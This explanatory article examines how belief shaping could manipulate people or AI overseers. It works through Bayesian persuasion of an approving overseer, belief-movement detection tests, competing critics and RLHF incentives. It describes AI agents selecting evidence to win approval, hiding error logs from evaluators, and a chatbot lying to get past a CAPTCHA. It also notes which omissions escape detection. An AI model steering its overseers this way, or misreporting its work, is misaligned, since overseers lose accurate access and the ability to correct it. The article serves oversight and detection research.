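# Could belief-shaping methods be used to manipulate people or AI overseers, and what would detect it?

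## What belief shaping is and when it becomes manipulation

Belief shaping is choosing actions or messages for their effect on what another agent will believe. A teacher does it by picking a good example, and a card player by bluffing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do it whenever they explain or argue. The target, meaning the agent whose belief is at stake, may be a person who wants advice or an overseer, which is a person or another AI system that judges, grades or approves what an AI does.

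*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) describes a way to train game-playing agents to steer what other players believe about their hidden roles. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In an appendix, Sane and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could in principle train agents that "systematically deceive human users", and they call for work on counter-deception methods. They also note that the method needs a fixed game with a known list of roles and does not extend to open-ended deception in ordinary language. It also has benign uses, such as training robots whose intentions human partners can read more easily.

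### Belief as a probability

A belief, in this field, is the probability an agent gives to a claim. Bayes' rule states how that probability should change when evidence arrives. Take each hypothesis, multiply its current probability by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescale so that the results add up to one. For a hypothesis z and an observed action a:

b′(z) = P(a | z) · b(z) / Σ P(a | z′) · b(z′)

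Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses z′.

Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that a piece of software works, and the AI agent that wrote it reports that every test it ran passed. The reviewer expects to see this report 90% of the time if the software works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, since a handful of tests can miss a fault. The reviewer's confidence therefore rises to (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72, or 87.5%. But suppose the agent chose its tests to raise the reviewer's confidence, so that all of them would pass 90% of the time whether or not the software works. The report then carries no information, and a reviewer who knew this would stay at 70%. A reviewer who didn't know would still move to 87.5%, even though every sentence in the report may be true.

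Sane and colleagues apply the same rule to one player's belief about another's role, but they don't require the observer to do the calculation. In their method, the "belief" is the shaper's model of what the observer is likely to infer. Not requiring the calculation matters outside games too, because people rarely hold exact probabilities, and a language model has no list of claims and percentages that anyone could look up. For a language model, "belief" means giving the same answer when the question is reworded or the setting changes.

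### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, is any influence that aims to change a belief or an action through communication, including by giving good reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes similar distinctions and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) leaves that question open, since philosophers disagree about whether deception is a kind of manipulation or the reverse. Coercion works by leaving someone no acceptable alternative, for instance through a threat, and its victims usually know it is happening.

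Belief shaping can take any of these forms. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an AI fitness assistant uses rational persuasion when it explains how exercise benefits the heart, but it manipulates if its developers trained it to maximise engagement and it withholds the risks of exercising too much.

Many cases are harder to classify, such as a report that is true but selective. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. Anna sincerely believes that her thesis is true and justified. She knows a fact that Bob would probably count against it, but she thinks it would mislead him, so she leaves it out. Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob even if Anna is right, because Bob wants to judge on all the evidence he would find relevant, and Anna's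 method works only while he doesn't know about it.

That argument depends heavily on what Bob expects. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that salespeople advocate, so an omission in those settings is not rational manipulation. Neither is leaving something out for lack of time. In debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the judge should likewise expect each side to be partial. But a supervisor reads an AI agent's progress report as the full story, so the same omission there can be rational manipulation. If the agent's own test results point to a fault, the agent also lacks Anna's sincerity, and the report is simply misleading.

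Flattery combined with a sound argument is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics commonly called manipulative, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgment. None of the ten completely bypasses the target's deliberation, so a usable definition has to include weakening it. The same text, such as a compliment followed by three good reasons to approve a piece of work, can have different effects. The compliment changes nothing if the reader would have approved on the reasons alone, but it weakens their reasoning if it makes them check less carefully, even though the argument is sound.

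A confident honest error is the opposite case, because it creates a false belief without manipulation. Language models are prone to confabulate, or produce plausible-sounding falsehoods, which can leave a user as misinformed as a lie would. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that assistants can literally intend to create a false belief, but they note that researchers can give "intention" an operational meaning. One workable version checks whether errors turn up mainly where a falsehood would earn more reward. Such errors are much harder to excuse as honest mistakes than errors that fall in all directions. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* illustrates a middle ground with people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they choose what to share without concern for whether it is true.

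Nudges are subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often if the surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging see nothing manipulative in choosing between the two deliberately, because the figures are equivalent and the surgeon has to put one of them first. A reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to shove a rival out of the door. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. An AI system that summarises evidence for an overseer always faces the surgeon's choice, since it has to put some item first.

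### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. This view is attractive because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly, and because it fits the common unease about software that influences people without their noticing. If it were right, detection would almost completely solve the problem, because influence that the target has noticed would no longer count as manipulation.

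Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden, and gives examples. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. A worker openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink and makes no secret of wanting the promotion they are both up for. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, notices more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but starts to doubt her plans anyway. In the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The soldiers did not believe the promise, but it made the troops unsure of one another, and the army withdrew the Black units.

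Besides appealing to intuitions about cases, Klenk argues against the view that manipulation must be hidden by pointing to its consequences. On that view, a car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride stops being manipulative the moment the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulated the buyer then depends on how alert the buyer was, which seems backwards, and the natural policy is to educate the victims instead of restraining the manipulators. Defenders could avoid this objection by requiring only that the manipulator try to hide the influence, but Susser and colleagues reject that weaker version.

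Klenk proposes indifference, rather than covertness, as the mark of manipulation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to affect another person and disregard whether their means reveal to that person any reasons there may be for the effect. The surgeon therefore manipulates patients if the framing is there because it moves them, whether or not it informs them. This definition is broad enough to include parents who steer small children, and Klenk accepts that much manipulation in this sense is permissible. Much of what an engagement-driven system shows its users would also qualify. Indifference is therefore a good standard for judging how a company designed a system, but a poor one for deciding whether to flag a single message.

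Treating covertness as a matter of degree is more useful for detection. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and suggests how little people understand of how the system works as a rough proxy. By that proxy, many AI systems may already be covert. The wording of a message offers little help with detection. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. A monitor that relies on phrasing alone will therefore miss manipulation and flag honest interactions.

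### Harm to a person and error in an overseer

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's ability to decide, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes a belief or action in a way that goes against the person's interests. A failed guilt trip causes process harm but not outcome harm. Breakey's Bob may have grounds for complaint even if he ends up with a true belief. Some legal definitions focus mainly on outcomes, but a developer testing a model before release cannot wait for those. The developer can inspect the model's behaviour in advance, and experimenters cannot ethically inflict serious harm to see whether it occurs.

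Process harm is hard to locate when the target is an AI overseer, because it is an open question whether a language model has any autonomy to violate. Oversight does not depend on the answer. If an AI grader passes faulty code because the accompanying note sounded confident, the verdict is wrong and harms whoever relies on the code. "Weakening the target's reasoning" can still be defined here as changing the verdict through features that have no bearing on whether the work is correct. One can test for that by holding the work fixed and varying the tone, the compliments or the order of the points. The test is imperfect because confidence is real evidence when it comes from a source whose confidence has tracked its accuracy.

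Human overseers can suffer both kinds of harm. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts and say that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, access to what is going on, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. They note that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, and that a confident narrative can encourage automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated systems. Belief shaping undermines only the supervisor's access to what is going on, leaving a supervisor who has the power and authority to stop the agent but sees no reason to.

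### Ability, tendency and notice

Evidence on manipulation can help show whether a system can manipulate, whether it tends to, or whether anyone would notice, but results on one of these questions reveal little about the others. Ability is measured as efficacy, which is how far an attempt changes the target's beliefs or actions. Propensity is how often a model attempts manipulation under given conditions. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in experiments with 10,101 people and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. They call the efficacy they measured *persuasive* because a change of mind may owe as much to the good arguments in a conversation as to the bad ones.

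The words "under given conditions" matter because those experiments gave the model different instructions. In one arm, the instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics, so the results show what it does on request. In another, they gave it a covert goal and told it not to deceive, but did not mention manipulative tactics. That arm comes closer to showing what the model tends to do, though the covert goal still prompts its behavior. Notice also depends on who is looking. A user may miss in a single chat what an outside monitor would find obvious across a thousand.

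Finally, an AI system can manipulate people even when nobody asked it to. Sometimes a person does ask, as when a fraudster has a model write a text message in the voice of a child in distress. But Klenk also describes website software that tries out several designs and automatically keeps whichever sells best, which can turn out to be a manipulative one. Gabriel and colleagues recount a case that falls in between. People gave a chatbot the task of getting past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The chatbot wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and came up with a lie to get a person to solve the puzzle for it. Any manipulation by the agents that Sane and colleagues train is also learned rather than requested, since their reward comes from the game and does not specify deception. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect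 against manipulation learned this way, because nobody requests it.

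## How a rational observer can be steered, and what the movement of beliefs reveals

Learning how the agent chose its tests would have kept the software reviewer at 70% instead of 87.5%, but openness about the evidence isn't a complete defence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that one party can steer another who updates correctly by Bayes' rule, knows exactly how the evidence was produced, and knows that the first party designed it to persuade them. Their example is a prosecutor who picks an investigation to put before a judge. The same numbers apply to an AI agent that needs approval to act.

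### An approval decision

An overseer must approve or block an action that an AI agent proposes. The action is either harmless or harmful, and before any testing both the overseer and the agent put the probability that it is harmless at 0.3. The overseer considers a wrong approval and a wrong block equally bad, so they approve if they think the action is at least 50% likely to be harmless. At exactly 50% they have no preference, and we assume they approve. The agent wants approval whether or not the action is harmless. It can't falsify a result, but it decides which test to run.

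If the agent runs no test, the overseer blocks everything. If it runs a perfect test, the overseer approves the 30% of actions that are harmless. The agent's best choice is a test that passes every harmless action and 3/7 of the harmful ones. Out of 100 proposed actions, all 30 harmless ones and 30 of the 70 harmful ones pass. An overseer who sees a pass therefore puts the probability of harmlessness at 30/60, or exactly 0.5, and approves. The other 40 actions fail, so the overseer is certain they are harmful and blocks them. The approval rate is 60%, twice what a perfect test would give, even though the overseer knows that 70% of the proposed actions are harmful.

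The overseer reasons correctly but gains nothing from the agent's test. With the test, they are right about the 30 harmless actions they approve and the 40 harmful ones they block. That is 70 in 100, the same as if they had blocked everything. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a larger version in which a human has to guess a string of yes-or-no facts, and an AI system with all the answers discloses information to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Even if the AI chooses, from the disclosure policies that are best for itself, the one that helps the human most, the human scores at most 1.5 times what they would have scored without help. The human gains nothing if the facts are independent of one another.

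In many cases besides this example, a target who does what the sender least wants is certain that this is right, while a target who does what the sender wants typically has only just enough evidence, because the sender has no reason to make the evidence more convincing than it needs to be. An overseer with a long record of decisions could look for this pattern of certain rejections and approvals bunched at the threshold. The pattern is a weak clue, though, because an agent can stay clear of the threshold and still often win approval. If its test passes a third of the harmful actions instead of 3/7, a pass raises the overseer's belief to 0.56, and the agent wins approval 53% of the time.

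The agent's gain also depends on the overseer having only two options. The overseer grants access once their belief reaches 0.5, so raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 gets the agent access, while lowering it to 0 leaves the agent no worse off, since access would have been refused at 0.3 anyway. If the overseer could instead grant a share of access equal to their belief, and the agent valued access in proportion to that share, the average grant would be 0.3 under any test, and the agent would gain nothing by choosing one test over another.

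### Why the average belief stays put

That last claim follows from a constraint on every correct updater. Call the prior p, and let the test have several possible results s. By Bayes' rule, the belief after result s is P(s | harmless) · p / P(s). To find the average later belief, weight each of these by how often the result occurs and add them up:

Σ P(s) · P(s | harmless) · p / P(s) = p · Σ P(s | harmless) = p

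The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible results add up to one. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A sender can spread out a rational target's beliefs but can't raise their average. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that any spread of beliefs averaging to the prior can be produced by some test.

The constraint limits how far the overseer can be steered. Every approval requires a belief of at least 0.5, and the beliefs must average 0.3, so the overseer can approve at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of proposals. In general, the maximum approval rate is the prior divided by the threshold, so the overseer can lower it by raising the threshold. If they announce that they will approve only at 0.9, the maximum falls to a third, and the agent has to offer a test that passes just one in 21 harmful actions. The overseer is then right about 97% of the time instead of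 70%. This rule is hard to stick to, because when the evidence leaves them at 0.6, approving is the better bet in that case. *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes the sender's advantage partly to making the first proposal, not only to private information, and supports this with simulations using two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

### What the model assumes

The agent in the example commits to a test before anyone knows the result, and it can't distort or conceal that result afterward. This is a strong assumption, but relaxing it does not help the agent against a rational overseer. If the agent already knew the truth and could say anything, it would call every action harmless, the overseer would ignore it, and the approval rate would fall to zero. If it could hide results but not forge them, an overseer who knew which test it ran would treat silence as a fail, and Kamenica and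 Gentzkow show that the outcomes would be the same as with commitment. They also show that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does, so 60% is the most the agent can achieve here.

Some real arrangements come close to commitment. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone, and a developer could register its safety tests the same way. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat a deployed model's fixed weights as a commitment, because the weights determine in advance how the model will respond to any conversation.

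The 60% ceiling on approvals holds only if the overseer knows how the agent selects its evidence. An overseer who mistakenly believes the test is perfect becomes certain that an action is safe whenever it passes. The agent can then use a test that passes everything and win approval every time, even though 70% of the approved actions are harmful. Telling overseers how an agent selects its evidence is well worth doing because it lowers the worst case from 100% approval to 60%, though that is still above the 30% of actions that deserve approval.

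The intermediate case is an overseer who doesn't know whose side the agent is on. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI adviser that either is aligned with the person it advises or tries to harm them. The hostile type must keep its reports consistent with what the person already knows, or it reveals that it is hostile. Anything an overseer can find out independently therefore narrows the range of plausible false reports.

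Language models are getting better at the sender's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had models try to persuade other models and compared the results with the predictions of Bayesian persuasion. Larger models disclosed information in patterns closer to those predictions, and how much the sender could gain depended strongly on the receiver's prior belief.

### The belief-movement test

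If a rational target's beliefs follow a fixed law, a violation shows that something has gone wrong. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test that needs only a record of someone's beliefs over time, not the evidence behind them. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in belief, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty is b(1 − b) for a belief b, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a correct updater, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. People who keep changing their minds without becoming surer are probably overreacting, and people who become certain with hardly any movement are probably relying too much on what they already believed.

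The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief goes from b to b′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(b′ − b)² − [b(1 − b) − b′(1 − b′)] = (2b − 1)(b − b′)

For a correct updater, b′ averages to b, so the right-hand side averages to zero. It is positive on average if beliefs drift toward 0.5 and negative if they drift away from it.

In the approval example, the belief rises by 0.2 in 60% of cases and falls by 0.3 in the other 40%. Expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It ends at 0.25 after a pass or zero after a fail, which averages 0.15, so the expected reduction is also 0.06. The same calculation for other tests and overseers gives the following.

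| Test and overseer | Approved | Harmful share of approvals | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 30% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Agent's 3/7 test, overseer knows how it works | 60% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Agent's 3/7 test, overseer thinks it is perfect | 60% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test that passes everything, overseer thinks it is perfect | 100% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.21 |

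The belief-movement test doesn't distinguish between the cases in the first two rows. It misses selective evidence shown to a rational observer because the observer is updating correctly, and the problem is how the evidence was chosen. It does detect the cases in the last two rows, where the overseer misreads what a pass means.

Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction can miss even gross deception. If the prior is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the term 2b − 1 is zero. The test that passes everything then takes a deceived overseer from 0.5 to certainty every time, yet movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin, in the 2019 draft of their paper, point out that someone who never sees a particular signal also passes this comparison. An agent that leaves out a whole line of testing, whatever it would have found, therefore leaves no trace in the overseer's beliefs. Leaving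 out only the bad results is easier to detect. Suppose the agent runs a perfect test and drops every fail, and the overseer, unaware in those cases that a test took place, stays at 0.3. Average belief then rises to 0.51, and movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by an average of 0.084.

The test needs a fair amount of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, total movement of at least 3, which would take 50 decisions with movement of 0.06 each. The test also needs a baseline, because people fail it even when nobody is steering them, so an alarm set at zero excess movement would go off constantly. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In simple models, Augenblick and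 Rabin link excess movement to overreaction and neglect of prior information, and too little movement to underreaction and confirmation bias.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A manipulator could therefore push a person's belief up by delivering the favourable evidence in many weak pieces and the unfavourable evidence all at once. A rational target would reach the same final belief however the evidence was divided.

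### Language models as updaters

An agent could exploit any systematic error in how an AI overseer updates its beliefs, so the practical question is how far that updating falls short of the rational ideal. Researchers have run versions of these tests on language models since at least 2024. Some researchers have a second model read the first one's text and score how strongly it endorses each claim.

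He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's current belief predicts which way that belief will move next. A rational updater's beliefs form a martingale, a sequence whose next value equals the current one on average. The researchers regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. A rational updater would have a slope of zero, while a positive slope means entrenchment, in which high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. When six models reasoned step by step under three kinds of instruction in three domains, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. Telling the models to think critically reduced entrenchment in forecasting but not in the other two domains.

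In one of those domains, which closely resembles oversight, the model acted as the chair who accepts or rejects a scientific paper after reading the abstract, the reviews and the replies. The average slope was 0.086, so a belief of 0.8 gained about 0.05 per reasoning step relative to a belief of 0.2. In forecasting, entrenched setups were also less accurate, but He and colleagues could not show the same for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

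Models can make the opposite error when they receive new data. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose batches of laboratory experiments, see the results and choose again. The paper applied both the regression and the movement test, and all five models overreacted. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without receiving new evidence. An AI overseer could well hold on to its first impression while it thinks and then give too much weight to the first data an agent shows it. Nobody was trying to steer the models in either study, so how much an agent could gain from these habits is unknown.

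Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how others had used the tests. If a belief stays at 0.5 but the scoring model reads it first as 0.6 and then correctly, the record shows a fall that never happened. Random misreadings therefore look like overreaction. In a simulation, realistic noise made a perfectly rational agent show excess movement of 0.024 and a slope of −0.035, and both went to roughly zero after a correction. Akke and colleagues' own result survives that correction. The study by He and colleagues did not correct for noise, but noise pushes the slope down and the study found a slope above zero, so random misreading can't explain the entrenchment and may have hidden some of it. The correction assumes that successive errors are unrelated, which would be false if the scoring model always mistook a confident tone for a confident belief.

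Beliefs can also drift with no evidence and no persuader. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A monitor that treated every predictable shift as a sign of manipulation would raise false positives here. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates during strategic games matched Bayesian updates fairly well at first, but less well as the interaction went on. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal states were closer to the Bayesian answer than the beliefs the models stated.

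The order of the evidence matters too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models came close to Bayesian updating, but the order in which they saw the evidence made some difference, and they still departed from Bayesian updating when the prompt told them to follow it. An agent that reports all of its findings truthfully can therefore still influence an AI overseer by choosing their order.

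*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives conditions that a model's stated beliefs and its choices must meet together. According to the paper, meeting them shows only that, on the cases tested, the model is indistinguishable from some rational decision-maker who holds those beliefs. It doesn't show that the model holds them, let alone that the beliefs are true or that the evidence behind them was selected fairly.

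### When senders compete

Since no test on the overseer's beliefs can expose well-chosen evidence, a more promising remedy is a second source with a reason to show what the first left out. Suppose a critic, another AI agent, wants the overseer to block everything, and either agent can run any test it likes on a proposal. After the first agent's 3/7 test, a pass leaves the overseer's belief that the action is harmless at 0.5. The critic then gains by running a perfect test, because the overseer will block the half of passing actions that turn out to be harmful. The critic has the same incentive at any belief between 0.5 and certainty. Below 0.5 the overseer blocks the action, so the first agent gains from further testing, which might show that some of the actions are harmless. One agent or the other therefore has a reason to reveal more until the belief reaches 0 or 1, so the overseer learns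 the truth even though neither agent cares about it.

Adversarial courts rest on similar reasoning, but the result does not always hold. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can increase or decrease how much senders reveal, depending on which tests each sender has available. Roughly, if each sender can, acting alone, add to what the others reveal and so reach any more informative outcome, competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, whatever their preferences. Otherwise, competition leaves the target with less information under some preferences. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they assume that every sender can run any test, including one that depends on the others' results, and find that greater competition tends to bring out more information.

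For oversight, this means that the critic's access and its opposition to the first agent's interests matter equally. A critic that sees only the first agent's summary can't run the perfect test, so the argument for full disclosure fails. If the critic also wants approval, perhaps because it is a copy of the first agent, it has no reason to add anything to the 3/7 test, and the overseer still approves 60% of proposals.

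In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information revealed and raised the receiver's earnings, but the senders stopped short of the full disclosure predicted by the theory. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models senders who each want the receiver to choose their own proposal, like developers competing for a customer. In that model, each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

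Senders don't always have to be strictly opposed. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which wants good treatment for the patient but also favours its sponsor's drugs. No single system is trustworthy, but averaging their goals cancels the commercial biases and leaves the doctor's own goal. More generally, suppose that some weighted combination of the systems' goals is close to the user's, and that a perfectly aligned system could have led the user to the best action. Then in every equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own system alone, the user does about as well as they would have with that aligned system. This guarantee also requires the user to know how each system behaves and make the best use of that knowledge. If the user instead evaluates all the systems and relies on the single best one, a similar guarantee holds without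 any assumption about what a perfectly aligned system could have taught them.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such combinations exist by producing 100 variants of a prompt that expressed one set of ethical judgments and having a language model judge 1,000 scenarios under each. The best weighted combination came much closer to the original judgments than the best single variant did. They found similar results for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion surveys. But rephrasing a prompt tends to produce errors in different directions, which can offset each other. If every available system is biased toward whatever wins approval, no weighting of them removes that bias, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

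## Why training on feedback can reward influence over the evaluator

AI systems may well share a bias toward whatever wins approval, because most language models are trained partly on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some training runs replace the people with an automated grader, such as a program that tests code. An evaluator is any overseer, human or automated, whose judgment determines the reward.

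Training on feedback can teach a model to influence its evaluator because the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict, which depends on what the evaluator believes about the answer. An evaluator can't mark down a fault they don't know about, so an answer can earn a better verdict by being better or by only looking better. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. If the model happens to produce outputs during training that raise the evaluator's opinion without improving the work, it will produce more of them, even if nobody intended this and the model has no plan to influence the evaluator.

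The premises are hard to dispute when a person gives the ratings, but the conclusion holds only if appearing to do well earns more reward than actually doing well on at least some tasks. The model must also happen, during training, to find ways of appearing to do well. Researchers disagree mostly about how often that happens.

### The path through the evaluator's belief

Researchers draw arguments like this as causal influence diagrams. These graphs have nodes for the agent's actions, its utility (here, the reward) and everything else that matters, with an arrow from each node to whatever it directly affects. For a model that writes code for a human rater, one arrow runs from the model's answer to the quality of the code, and another to the comments and claims around it. Both affect what the rater sees, which affects the rater's belief, then the score, and finally the reward.

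An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if influencing that variable would help it earn utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose its effect on this variable separately from all its other effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to the utility.

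The rater's belief meets this condition because the model can affect its reward only through that belief. A student's belief also meets it when a school pays teachers by exam results, so the test identifies a reason to influence a belief without distinguishing informing someone from misleading them. If the rater could see everything and judge it perfectly, the model could raise the rater's opinion only by improving the code. The problem arises when changing the presentation raises that opinion more easily than improving the code does.

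### When influence counts as deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for diagrams of this type in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees the move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

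A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and earns 1. If it defends, it looks strong and earns 2. So the signaller always defends, and the target's best reply is to attack only signallers that retreat.

The definition builds on definitions of belief and intention. An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. The target believes that the weak signaller is strong, because the target holds back but would have attacked had it seen the weakness. An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for acting, so it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A weak signaller defends in order to prevent an attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2.

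On this definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. The weak signaller meets all three conditions. An agent that makes an honest mistake about its own work does not meet the third, because it believes what it says.

The definition refers only to behaviour, so it can be applied to AI systems whose inner states are in dispute. For a model that writes reassuring comments on faulty code, one would check whether it still writes them when approval is certain. Such checks are difficult to run at scale. Sahbane and colleagues could test every possible situation in their games, but they warn that this may become intractable for larger problems.

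### An evaluator who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what an AI learns from RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The evaluator reads only a log. The log always shows a successful CUDA installation. It also shows a failed one, unless the agent adds a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or stopped after installing the drivers.

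The evaluator values the drivers alone at 1, the drivers and CUDA together at 11, an openly reported CUDA failure at −4 and a hidden one at −5. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden and a 50% chance that only the drivers were installed. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an admitted failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 on average, although it is really worth 3. Reporting errors is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly.

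The table gives these values, along with those for a case in which CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is very suspicious.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
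| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value. In the 50% case, that is hiding errors, unless the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. But suspicion can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the 10% case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A suspicious evaluator would take the resulting silence for a cover-up, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

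Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating the work. They prove that in their model, when each outcome always produces the same observation, any policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to a truly optimal one shows at least one of these behaviours.

Hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's ratings if the evaluator knew the agent's habits and, like the informed overseer in the approval example, treated silence as a failure. Real raters don't have that knowledge, and the agent's habits change during training. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm an exact model of what the evaluator would believe on seeing each log. In three of four test cases, the agent then learned the best policy. In the 50% case it still hid errors, because a successful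 installation looks the same with or without the suppressing command, so the algorithm could not learn from the feedback which of the two the evaluator preferred.

### Experiments with human raters

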